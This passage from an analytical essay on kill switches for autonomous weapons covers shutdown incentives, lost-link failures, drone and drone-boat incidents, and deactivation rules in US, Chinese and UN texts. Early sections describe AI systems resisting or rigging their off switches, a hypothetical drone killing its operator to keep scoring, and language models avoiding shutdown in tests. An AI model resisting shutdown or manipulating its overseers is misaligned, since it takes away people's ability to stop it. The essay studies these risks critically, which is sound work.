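A bigger limitation is that the human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files and can see whether the code suits an old or a new operating system. Only the human knows which system the computer runs. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system (−5), and old code fails harmlessly on the new one (−1). All four combinations are equally likely.

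If the assistant always asks, the human does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Even though the human is perfectly rational, both do better if the assistant sometimes bypasses the switch.

A weapon and its operator can easily have different information. A missile's camera may show details that the operator can't see, while the operator may have heard about a ceasefire. Garber and colleagues show that if the machine can send everything it observes, the human can make every decision without any loss. But that requires a link with enough capacity, and giving the human only somewhat more information can make the machine defer less.

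### Rewarding the machine for stopping

Designers can give the machine points for letting itself be switched off, but the number has to be right. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows that a machine given too few points has an incentive to prevent the shutdown, while one given too many has an incentive to cause it.

In the example above, carrying on is worth 7.5 points. If obeying a stop earns 2 points, the machine loses 5.5 points each time it is stopped, so it benefits from preventing a stop if it loses fewer points by doing so. If obeying earns 12, the machine gains 4.5 points by being stopped, and may do something alarming so that a person presses the button, which in a weapon would be worse than ignoring the switch.

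A reward of exactly 7.5 points for being stopped would match the value of carrying on, but it would be too low once the camera gets a clear view and success looks more likely. Soares and colleagues therefore study a method that keeps adjusting the reward as the situation changes, so that being stopped and carrying on always have equal value.

Even this method has faults. It gives the machine no reason to keep its off switch working, or to give up anything, however small, to make other machines under its control obey the switch too. The machine may also gain by rigging the switch, because the method values each action by its average outcome in cases where nobody presses the switch. Suppose heads in a coin toss is worth 10 and tails 0, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the machine builds an arm that presses the switch on tails, the average includes only heads, and the calculated value rises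 to 10 even though the chance of heads hasn't changed.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues for making shutdown the machine's actual goal, so that an AI that escaped human control would switch itself off. A major challenge, according to the paper, is that the AI might behave alarmingly to get people to shut it down. That challenge looks very hard to meet for a weapon, which has so many ways to alarm people.

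A more practical option is a cut-off that the planner cannot operate or block, like the independent path that protects against intruders. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to rely on restraints that a machine still has a reason to get around, because a clever enough machine might succeed. That objection is strong for a machine of general intelligence but much weaker for a missile that can only steer, climb and dive.

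### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023, a US Air Force officer described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence missiles. The story spread as an account of a real simulation, but the officer later said that it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run it. In the scenario, the drone's operator sometimes forbade a strike, so the drone killed the operator. After it was trained to lose points for doing this, it destroyed the communications tower instead.

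The scenario is therefore no evidence about how any drone behaves. It is sound as a thought experiment, and it matches a warning by Soares and colleagues that penalising one way of avoiding a stop leaves the machine with an incentive to find others. For something similar to happen, the software would have to connect the operator with the lost points, be able to attack its own side, and calculate that doing so would improve its score.

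Colijn and Podar (2025) apply the same idea to real weapons in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calling it the "stop button problem". In their scenario, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit as a crisis eases, but the unit keeps operating because it treats the recall as contrary to its order to "defend at all costs". They state in their summary table that AI resists shutdown, but in the text they claim only that it may do so under specific conditions.

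Colijn and Podar's scenario is hypothetical. They report no test of it and no weapon that has behaved this way. Their only source for the problem is a paper by Soares and colleagues, who write that simple agents are straightforward to program to stop. The difficulty, they write, begins when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling its shutdown code or manipulating the people in charge. Colijn and Podar are right that operators can't always intervene, but jamming, lack of time and intruders are much better documented reasons than software that resists being stopped.

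### Which weapons plan ahead

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with AI or uncrewed operation, some in service and others in development. They don't sort the systems by whether the software plans, and makers seldom publish how the software works. The table below roughly sorts a few deployed systems by their described uses.

| Use | Examples | What the software probably chooses | Could a stop count as a loss? |
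|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones | Lancet, Kargu | Which object looks like a target, and how to steer towards it | Not without added planning |
| Swarm coordination | Hivemind | Which drone goes where | Possibly, as a drone lost to the task |
| Advice to commanders | Project Maven, Lavender | What to show or suggest to people | Not in flight, as people order the attack |

A recogniser that only compares pictures and steers does not plan, so it cannot take its off switch into account. It will carry out an abort command if the command arrives and the rest of the weapon works. There is no public evidence of a deployed weapon whose software factors its own shutdown into its decisions.

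A controller that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it, even if it doesn't plan explicitly. This can happen if each interruption during training lowers its score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some training methods can learn as if the interruptions had never happened, as long as their frequency is limited.

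Language models can make plans, and some have avoided shutdown in tests. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) found in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that external stop signals are unreliable and also halt harmless agents.

A milder form of the problem may enter service first, in drone swarms. Software that coordinates 20 drones has to replace those that the enemy shoots down. If it treats a drone that an operator has called off as lost, it will send another to the same target. The abort command therefore has to turn back the drone and cancel the attack for the whole swarm.

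## From 2022: AI guidance that keeps working when the radio link is lost

An abort command can turn back a drone or a swarm only if it arrives, and in the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, radio commands often don't get through. Both armies attack with small drones that an operator steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera, and both protect their positions with jammers, which drown out the signals. Each side has therefore begun to put target recognition on the drone itself, so that it can finish an attack without a radio link. Such a drone can reach a target protected by a jammer, but its operator may be unable to call it back.

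### Why the abort command fails near the target

A radio-controlled drone depends on two signals. Video travels from the drone to the operator, and commands travel from the operator to the drone. A jammer disturbs the receivers nearest to it, because the strength of a radio signal falls roughly with the square of the distance. In an invented example, the operator's 1-watt transmitter is 10 km from the drone, and a 10-watt jammer beside the target is 500 metres from it. At the drone, the jammer's signal is stronger by a factor of

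(10 / 1) × (10,000 / 500)² = 4,000

The drone flies away from its operator and towards the jammer, so the link is worst in the last seconds of the attack, when the camera gives the best view of the target. The operator may still receive video after the drone stops receiving commands, because the jammer is much further from the operator's receiver than from the drone's. An operator could then watch a child walk into the picture and be unable to turn the drone away.

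Jamming also affects satellite navigation. The American company Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. According to a person with direct knowledge, cited in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, the company misunderstood how terrain and Russian jamming could upset the drones' flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming, and that an updated model delivered in December 2023 had dealt with the problems.

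Since 2024, both armies have countered jamming by flying drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. The operator stays in control and can abort until the last moment, unless the cable breaks. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can catch on trees.

On-board recognition has no such limit. In its milder form, the operator picks a target on the screen and the drone then follows it without help. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that armies had so far used machine vision on a large scale only in this way. The fully autonomous form leaves the final choice of target to the software. The difference matters a great deal for recall. A drone that locks on 500 metres from its target and flies at 25 metres per second is beyond recall for

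500 / 25 = 20 seconds

while one that flies 30 km without a link is beyond recall for 20 minutes. Much more can change at a target in 20 minutes, and nobody looks at it again before the drone arrives.

A designer could still include an abort command in a drone with onboard recognition. The drone could keep a receiver and obey any valid command that gets through, though whether one does would depend largely on the enemy's jammers.

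### Continue, return, circle, land or explode

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it stops receiving its operator's signals, a state engineers call lost link, and every choice puts somebody at risk.

| Response | What the drone does | Who is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Attacks as planned | People who have come near the target since the last contact |
| Return | Flies home, possibly still armed | People under the route, and its own side when it lands |
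| Circle | Waits for the link until its battery or fuel runs low | Other aircraft, and people below when it comes down |
| Land | Comes down on the nearest suitable ground | Whoever finds it |
| Self-destruct | Blows itself up | People under the debris |

A drone that has lost its link can return to base only if it knows where it is, and the enemy may be jamming satellite navigation as well as the link. Many small attack drones also lack the battery for a return flight. Large, expensive drones can fail to return too. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes a drone worth about $3.9 million that lost contact with its ground station on 13 May 2009. It didn't return to its base, and nobody found a crash site.

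Circling works well when the link is lost only briefly. Since a jammer's effect is local, a drone that flies back a kilometre or two before circling may regain its link. It still needs an instruction for when the battery runs low, such as to crash at a set point on empty ground. Over a town, circling may only postpone the crash and make its location less predictable.

Landing and self-destruction both prevent the attack, but landing leaves a warhead where a civilian or an enemy soldier can pick it up. Self-destruction is better in that respect if the drone is over a field, but a bad choice if it has just passed over a crowded street. The response should therefore depend on the drone's position as well as the state of its link.

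### The Reaper that flew towards Tajikistan

In 2009, the US Air Force had to destroy one of its own MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones that pilots can fly by satellite from another continent. According to the Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, controllers lost control of the drone during a combat mission on 13 September, and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace.

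Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* adds details from Pentagon documents that WikiLeaks released the following year. The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. After controllers repeatedly failed to regain control, commanders sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* says the pilot used a Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, and quotes an Air Force spokesman who said the order came only after "exhausting all options". The controllers reportedly regained the link after the missile knocked out the engine, and steered the aircraft into a mountainside. Nobody on the ground reported injuries or damage.

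This went much better than the attempt to shoot down the runaway Hellcat in 1956. The fighter gave the Air Force a way to stop the drone that didn't depend on the drone's receiver, software or power supply. The drone was also slow, alone and over remote country. A fighter can't do the same against hundreds of small drones that each fly for a few minutes.

### If 600 of 1,000 drones lose contact

An army that launches many cheap drones has to think about rates rather than single aircraft. Suppose it sends out 1,000, that 600 lose contact on the way, and that commanders would want to call back 2 per cent of the attacks because a civilian has appeared or the target has turned out to be wrong. If that percentage is the same with and without contact, the number beyond recall is

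600 × 0.02 = 12

The operators can recall 8 of the other 400 drones. If every drone without contact continues, an abort command therefore prevents 8 of the 20 attacks that commanders would want to stop.

If every drone aborts on losing contact, the army prevents all 12 but gives up 600 attacks, of which it wanted 588. It loses

588 / 12 = 49

wanted attacks for each unwanted one it prevents. A commander who thinks only about winning the battle will hardly accept that. Someone who lives next to the target may think it a fair price. If commanders would have called back 10 per cent of the attacks, as they might in a town full of civilians, the ratio would drop to nine.

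The number of drones that lose contact cancels out of this ratio, but the enemy can change that number by jamming. An army whose drones always abort when they lose the link gives its enemy a good reason to buy more jammers, and could lose nearly all its attacks. An enemy gains much less from jamming drones that carry on without the link.

A rule that takes account of what the operator had already seen would do better than either extreme. Suppose that 450 of the 600 drones lose contact after an operator has confirmed the target, and that commanders would call back only 0.5 per cent of these. The other 150 lose contact earlier, and commanders would call back 6.5 per cent. The total is still 12:

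450 × 0.005 + 150 × 0.065 = 2.25 + 9.75 = 12

| Rule when contact is lost | Attacks given up | Unwanted attacks beyond recall |
|---|---|---|
| Always abort | 600 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 12 |
| Continue only if a person has confirmed the target | 150 | About 2 |

The third rule prevents about four-fifths of the unwanted attacks but gives up a quarter of the 600. It resembles the lock-on systems already in wide use, while fully autonomous targeting does not use it. The percentages are invented, so a real army would need its own figures, but a mistake is usually less likely if a person has looked recently.

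The 2 per cent is also an average, and sometimes many drones need to be stopped at once. If a ceasefire starts while 50 drones are in the air, commanders should want all 50 back. With 60 per cent out of contact, 30 would attack after the ceasefire. A time limit set before launch would help because it works without a radio link. Renewable permission would also stop them, but jamming would then cause many false stops.

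### Ten drones near Bakhmut

A Ukrainian drone maker has described a test in which drones were meant to continue without contact and had instructions to destroy anything in a given area. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the New Scientist report of the test to 10 June 2026 and the test itself to two years earlier.

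The maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said his side sent ten four-rotor drones towards the front line near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all," and adds that nobody could watch the video. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The evidence for the deaths is thin. It comes from one man's account, and the casualties were counted in a later inspection, in a place where soldiers were dying from many other weapons. The piloted drones could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not necessarily what had hit them. Small Wars Journal introduces its assessment with "if true". Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the subject. The journal reports that he thinks Ukraine should change its rules against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.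 He is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, though these still need a person for the last step.

On the other hand, he takes some risk by describing a test that appears to conflict with his country's rules, and the technology is plausible. The test probably took place, and it may well have killed the two Russian soldiers. If so, it is probably the first known case in which weapons of this kind selected and killed people without anyone choosing each target.

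Once the quadcopters had left, their only limits were their battery life and the restrictions people had set beforehand. If a soldier had tried to surrender or a medical team had driven into the area, nobody would have known there was a reason to call off the attack, or been able to do so. An abort command needs a two-way link so that a person can see what is happening and send the order.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

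The better documented case is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya, a cheap winged drone that looks like a large model aeroplane, exploded at a petrol station and killed three civilians. They were 19, 41 and 48, according to Meduza, and the youngest was a university student.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes its account to Ukrainian officials, drone experts and people who had examined the wreckage. They believe operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software looked for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank.

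Several findings support this. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Each wreck the investigators opened contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image recognition and costs a few hundred dollars. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets. The supplier has little control over such a part once someone has resold it.

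Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the drone's software was not encrypted, so investigators could read its recognition code and see the terrain images it used to stay on course. They say the code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

The missing antennas and the radio silence show only that nobody was steering by radio. A drone with no target recognition could also fly to a chosen spot without a radio link by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The readable code is stronger evidence that the software picked the final target, but it comes from one side in the war. Journalists from The New York Times saw two other wrecks and photographed the computer in each, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article.

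The software also probably did not choose those people. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. It may have recognised a propane tank correctly and then hit the building on the way. That would be a steering error, which better recognition software would not have prevented. In any case, humans had made the decision to attack a petrol station in a city.

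A working abort command might have helped the civilians at the petrol station if an operator had seen them and wanted to spare them, but this drone could not have received one. Radio silence makes a drone harder to detect, but a silent drone can still carry a receiver, which can listen without transmitting. The builders may have left it out to save money and weight, or to prevent Ukraine from using it to interfere with the drone. They may also have seen no use for an abort command. Without a control link, the drone also had no command signal for Ukrainian jammers to block.

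Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says his country has also been testing target-selecting software in Russian-occupied Crimea. In August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from Ukraine's tests. These tests seem to conflict with the Ukrainian rule that Small Wars Journal describes, unless the rule allows exceptions for experiments.

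Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that jamming also weakens legal responsibility, because only what people did before launch can then count as human control. The operators in this case selected "a target category, not a victim". This is a reasonable objection, but a commander who launches a drone knowing that nobody can recall it has also made a decision, and investigators can judge that decision by what the commander knew about the place and the weapon. Judging it is harder when the drone leaves no sensor recording.

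### Long-range drones in the wrong country

Drones without a link also endanger people in countries that aren't fighting. Many long-range attack drones follow a route loaded before launch, and jamming or false satellite signals can push them off it. Even a small error grows over such distances. A drone that flies 600 km on a heading two degrees off ends up

600 × tan(2°) ≈ 21 km

to one side, which is easily enough to cross a border that runs beside the route.

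On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO fighters shot down some of them. Poland's government called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and its ally Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. Jamming could easily explain one stray drone but is a less convincing explanation for 20 in one night, although a single source of false signals could divert a whole group flying the same route.

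Stopping the drones was also dangerous. Something hit a house in the Polish village of Wyryki that night, and a Polish minister later said it was most likely a missile that a Polish jet had fired at the drones. Four days later, a Russian drone spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace while two F-16s followed it. The pilots were allowed to fire but held back because of the risk to people below.

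Ukrainian drones have strayed too. In March 2026, one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, close to the Russian border, without injuring anyone. Estonian officials thought it had been heading for a target in Russia.

A failsafe that keeps the warhead from arming outside a permitted area may not work if the drone has received a false position. Comparing the ground with stored pictures, as the Molniya apparently did, would give the drone a second estimate of its position that radio jamming can't affect. On-board vision could therefore reduce the number of drones that stray, though it also makes it easier for armies to operate them without a radio link. An owner who learns that a drone has strayed can at least warn the country it is flying over.

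### Drone boats that stopped in the way

Stopping looks much easier at sea, because a boat can switch off its engine and float. In 2025, the US Navy tested small uncrewed speedboats off California for Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones quickly. The trials showed that whether a boat can stop safely depends heavily on what else is nearby.

In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's control software. A Wall Street Journal passage reprinted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* says the boats rejected their inputs and "automatically idled". They drifted without power and became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says more than a dozen boats failed.

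Idling is a reasonable failsafe for a boat that can't accept its instructions, and safer than driving on at random. But in a follow-up report, four of the sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

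Anduril said the reported failures were typical of weapons development and did not indicate an underlying flaw in its technology. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company as admitting that "we do fail … a lot" and reports its explanation that the incidents were a small part of thousands of tests a year. Some failures are inevitable with that many tests, but this doesn't answer the sailors' complaint about how the company had advised them and whether anyone had checked the configuration.

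In July, one drone boat stalled and another rammed its side while officials were trying to fix a software problem, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The second boat went over the first one's deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as immobile and adrift, with the other approaching at high speed. At 30 knots, a boat covers 200 metres in 13 seconds, so a person on shore has little time to notice that it isn't turning. The Navy and the boats' makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment.

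The most dangerous accident happened on 23 June, as support vessels were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor with the drone boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy software supposedly disabled. One boat, running software from the defence company L3Harris, suddenly switched to autonomous mode. It then had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints this account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

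The drone sped off, crossed back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the towboat's captain into the water. He had no control over the drone, which then turned and came back at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third crew pulled the man out. The incident lasted about three minutes, and the towboat's captain escaped serious injury.

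The 80-metre rule probably made matters worse. Keeping a distance is sensible in open water, and might have prevented the July collision, but a boat on a tow line can't do it. The software needed a signal that the boat was under tow, or someone on the towboat needed a way to cut the towed boat's engine.

The Navy told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). According to Manson, a safety investigation traced it to an operator on the dock who had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this accident and the July collision involved software failures as well as human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the added autonomy software. These explanations are compatible, since one mistaken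 message should not be enough to start a boat beside a crewed vessel. Test ranges guard against a similar mistake by requiring an arm command before a destruct command.

L3Harris said the operator didn't work for the company, and that it stood behind the safety of its product. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon unit that had bought the software had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The Navy halted the activity for a safety review and added procedures. Manson also reports that the drone boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and that rival companies would start sharing safety lessons. The button is a good fix because a remote message can't press it, but it would help less once the boat is moving and nobody can reach it.

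Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reports that an outage of the Starlink satellite network cut contact with two dozen of the boats, which stopped and drifted for almost an hour. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates the outage to 18 August. The Navy had already noticed in April that Starlink struggled when many vehicles used it at once. A second, independent link would reduce the danger only if it had enough capacity for all the boats switching to it at once. One analyst told Reuters that the network's low cost and wide coverage still outweighed the risk of an outage.

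An idle boat near an enemy coast may be captured before it can be towed, a risk that two dozen idle boats off California don't face. In September 2026, Iran captured an American underwater drone, an older Anduril Dive-LD, near the Strait of Hormuz. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*, the drone had stopped working before its capture.

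## To November 2026: rules that a weapon must be possible to deactivate

The Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia could not receive an abort command, and no treaty required its builders to make that possible. The closest existing rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. An operator who has lost contact with a drone can't call off the attack, and probably won't learn of any reason to. The article also requires attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, which may mean choosing one they can recall. But it doesn't oblige anyone to build such a weapon, and some states, including the United States, have never joined the protocol.

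More specific rules on deactivation appear in American policy since 2012, a Chinese proposal, and a text that diplomats at the United Nations agreed on in September 2026.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operators intended, while the 2012 version limited only the time. A weapon that can't stay within both limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

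This is a failsafe, so it works without a radio link unless someone has falsified the weapon's position. It does not stop the weapon from attacking a wrong target inside the permitted area. The directive also sets no maximum time limit, so a commander could set a two-hour limit for a drone with 20 minutes of battery, and the limit would never take effect.

A second requirement is that the controls give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. It doesn't explicitly require a kill switch that works after launch, so a missile that its crew can deactivate only on the launcher could arguably meet it.

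The directive comes closest to requiring a kill switch in its definition of a supervised autonomous weapon, which must let operators step in and end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. Some supervised weapons, such as those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, are exempt from an extra review by senior officials, which gives developers a reason to include a working stop. The directive does not ban unsupervised autonomous weapons, but most of them need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it if the military need is urgent.

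The 2012 version also limited what semi-autonomous weapons could do if the uncrewed aircraft carrying them lost contact. They could still attack targets that an authorised person had already chosen, but they were not to select new ones. This is similar to the third rule in the example of 1,000 drones.

The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. A rewrite could also change any limits in suppliers' contracts that depend on department policy. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes reported wording from OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, agreed just after the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under that wording, OpenAI's system may not be used to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 uses the looser phrase "appropriate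 levels of human judgment".

### A system that behaves as intended

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. The last, "governable", requires it to design AI systems so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The version an advisory board recommended the year before mentioned both human and automated deactivation, but the adopted wording does not specify who or what deactivates the system.

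The principle is broader than the directive because it applies to all the Pentagon's AI, including software that only advises people. However, it concerns systems that misbehave, and a commander may also need to stop one that is working correctly, for example because a ceasefire has begun or a school bus has parked beside the target. Someone also has to notice the unintended behaviour first, and GAO's testers found that operators often failed to do so.

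The United States included a similar idea in a political declaration on military AI, which it launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding, and it mentions deactivation only as an example of a safeguard a state might use.

### China's five marks of an unacceptable weapon

China gave its position in working papers for the UN talks, most fully in July 2022. It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind. The table compares these characteristics with what investigators reported about the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

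| Characteristic | The drone in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | Yes |
| No human intervenes in or controls it during its whole task | Apparently yes |
| Nobody can terminate it once it has started | Apparently yes |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it looked for certain kinds of object |
| It learns by itself and outgrows what people expected | No sign of this |

If a weapon needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable, a manufacturer could escape the ban with a nominal off switch. A receiver that works for only the first kilometre of a 30-kilometre flight would make termination possible, so the weapon would no longer have the third characteristic. But most manufacturers wouldn't need the switch, because their weapons already lack the fourth and fifth. Few armies want a weapon that kills regardless of target, and such a weapon would be illegal anyway.

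China could close this gap by making any one characteristic enough for a ban. But the third characteristic alone would then ban many ordinary missiles, including some of China's own, because nobody can recall them after launch. China is therefore unlikely to mean this.

A nominal switch would not make the weapon acceptable, however, because the same paper requires an acceptable weapon to stay under human control at all times and people to be able to suspend it at any moment. The drone with the one-kilometre receiver fails that test as soon as it flies out of range. It is then neither unacceptable nor acceptable, and the paper doesn't settle what states may do with it. The test is also very strict if taken literally. Operators can't call off even a loitering munition with a wave-off function in the last seconds of its dive, or whenever a jammer blocks its link.

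### What "and/or" permits

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also includes the mine protocol with its numerical standard. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. Its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, states should keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons through measures that include ensuring they "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

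| Weapon | With "and/or" | If the draft had only "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with an abort command and a timer that destroys it | Complies | Complies |
| Drone with an abort command but no automatic mechanism | Complies | Does not comply |
| Drone without a receiver, but with a timer | Complies | Does not comply |
| Drone with neither | Does not comply | Does not comply |

The third row is the most important because it would let a state launch a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as the weapon destroys itself later. The word "timely" applies to deactivation but not to the automatic mechanisms, so the timer could be set to run out long after the attack. A drone that flies for 20 minutes and destroys itself after an hour would comply, although the timer would have an effect only if the drone had missed or failed to explode.

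Even the timer may be unnecessary. The December draft doesn't define self-deactivation. If states adopted the mine protocol's definition, under which a dead battery can be enough, the maker of a battery-powered attack drone might claim that the drone's battery is its self-deactivation mechanism. A lawyer could answer that someone can recharge the drone after it lands, but that answer is weaker if the battery is single-use.

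There are good reasons for not requiring both, though. A gun that automatically defends a warship needs an off switch, but it should not self-destruct on deck. A torpedo or sea mine may never be in radio contact, so an automatic mechanism may be the only practical one. A better rule might require a deactivation command for any weapon that can carry a receiver, and an automatic mechanism for any weapon that leaves its owner's possession. The warship's gun would then need only the command, and the Zaporizhzhia drone would have needed both.

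The draft doesn't define "timely" either. In the earlier example of a missile 30 km from its target, a stop had to take effect within 120 seconds, or within 33 seconds if the missile flew as fast as a BrahMos. For a drone boat waiting outside a port, an hour might be soon enough. A single time limit for all weapons would therefore make little sense, but states could define "timely" as early enough to prevent the harm that prompted the stop.

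The missing reliability figure is probably a bigger weakness. Suppose an army wants to stop 20 attacks. With a mechanism that works nine times in ten, two go ahead. With one that meets the test-range standard of 0.999, the average is

20 × 0.001 = 0.02

or one unwanted attack in every 50 such groups of 20. Both mechanisms would comply with the draft. A figure would also need test conditions, since the M85 bomblet did well on Norwegian gravel and badly in Lebanon. By August 2026, the draft had gained a requirement for predictability and reliability, according to ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross. As the Red Cross describes it, the requirement covers how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A kill switch isn't part of any of those functions.

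Other measures in the December draft would help to make up for a weak stop. Under the draft, states should limit where and how long a weapon operates, what types of target it attacks and how many attacks it makes. They should also ensure that it can't significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, including through machine learning during the mission, which would be useful if its software ever learned to avoid being stopped. The draft says only that states "should" take these measures, but a separate paragraph requires states to take them into account when they design, develop and use the weapons. If the draft became a treaty as it stood, a state would have to consider each measure but could arguably decide against it.

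### Did the measure survive in September?

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The draft still included deactivation on 1 September, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon among the parts of paragraph 36 that states should keep.

Two days later, the chair presented a revised text. According to an automatic transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), he said he had removed a paragraph asking states not to manufacture, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons they can't use lawfully, and had split one of the control measures in two, but he did not announce that he had dropped deactivation.

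On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye made a statement about paragraph 36(d). In the United Nations transcript, its delegate describes 36(d) as the measure on mission parameters, which had been third in the December draft. If the chair had split the first measure, mission parameters would have moved from (c) to (d), and deactivation from (d) to (e). The numbering is therefore consistent with the deactivation measure having survived, and it probably did, though this is an inference from other people's descriptions. Neither the chair nor Türkiye quoted the measure, so it is unclear whether the final version still has "and/or" or leaves "timely" undefined. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on 5 September that the agreed text was not yet public.

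The chair also explained which weapons the text covers. Coverage depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If soldiers send a weapon to attack a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a "specific group of targets", which can take the weapon outside the definition. If they specify only a category, such as fuel tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to attack, it is covered. The Zaporizhzhia drone would be covered on the investigators' account, while Storm Shadow, whose planners choose the building, probably would not. The deactivation measure therefore wouldn't apply to many weapons that nobody can call back after launch.

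Deleting the paragraph on manufacturing leaves another gap. Several countries regretted the deletion, and Germany said the issue belonged in any future negotiations. The text now concentrates on how states use these weapons and contains no call for states to stop making or selling a type that can't be used lawfully. A buyer can't easily add an independent receiver and cut-off to a drone that came without them, so the best time to require them is before the sale.

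### Does control mean being able to stop it?

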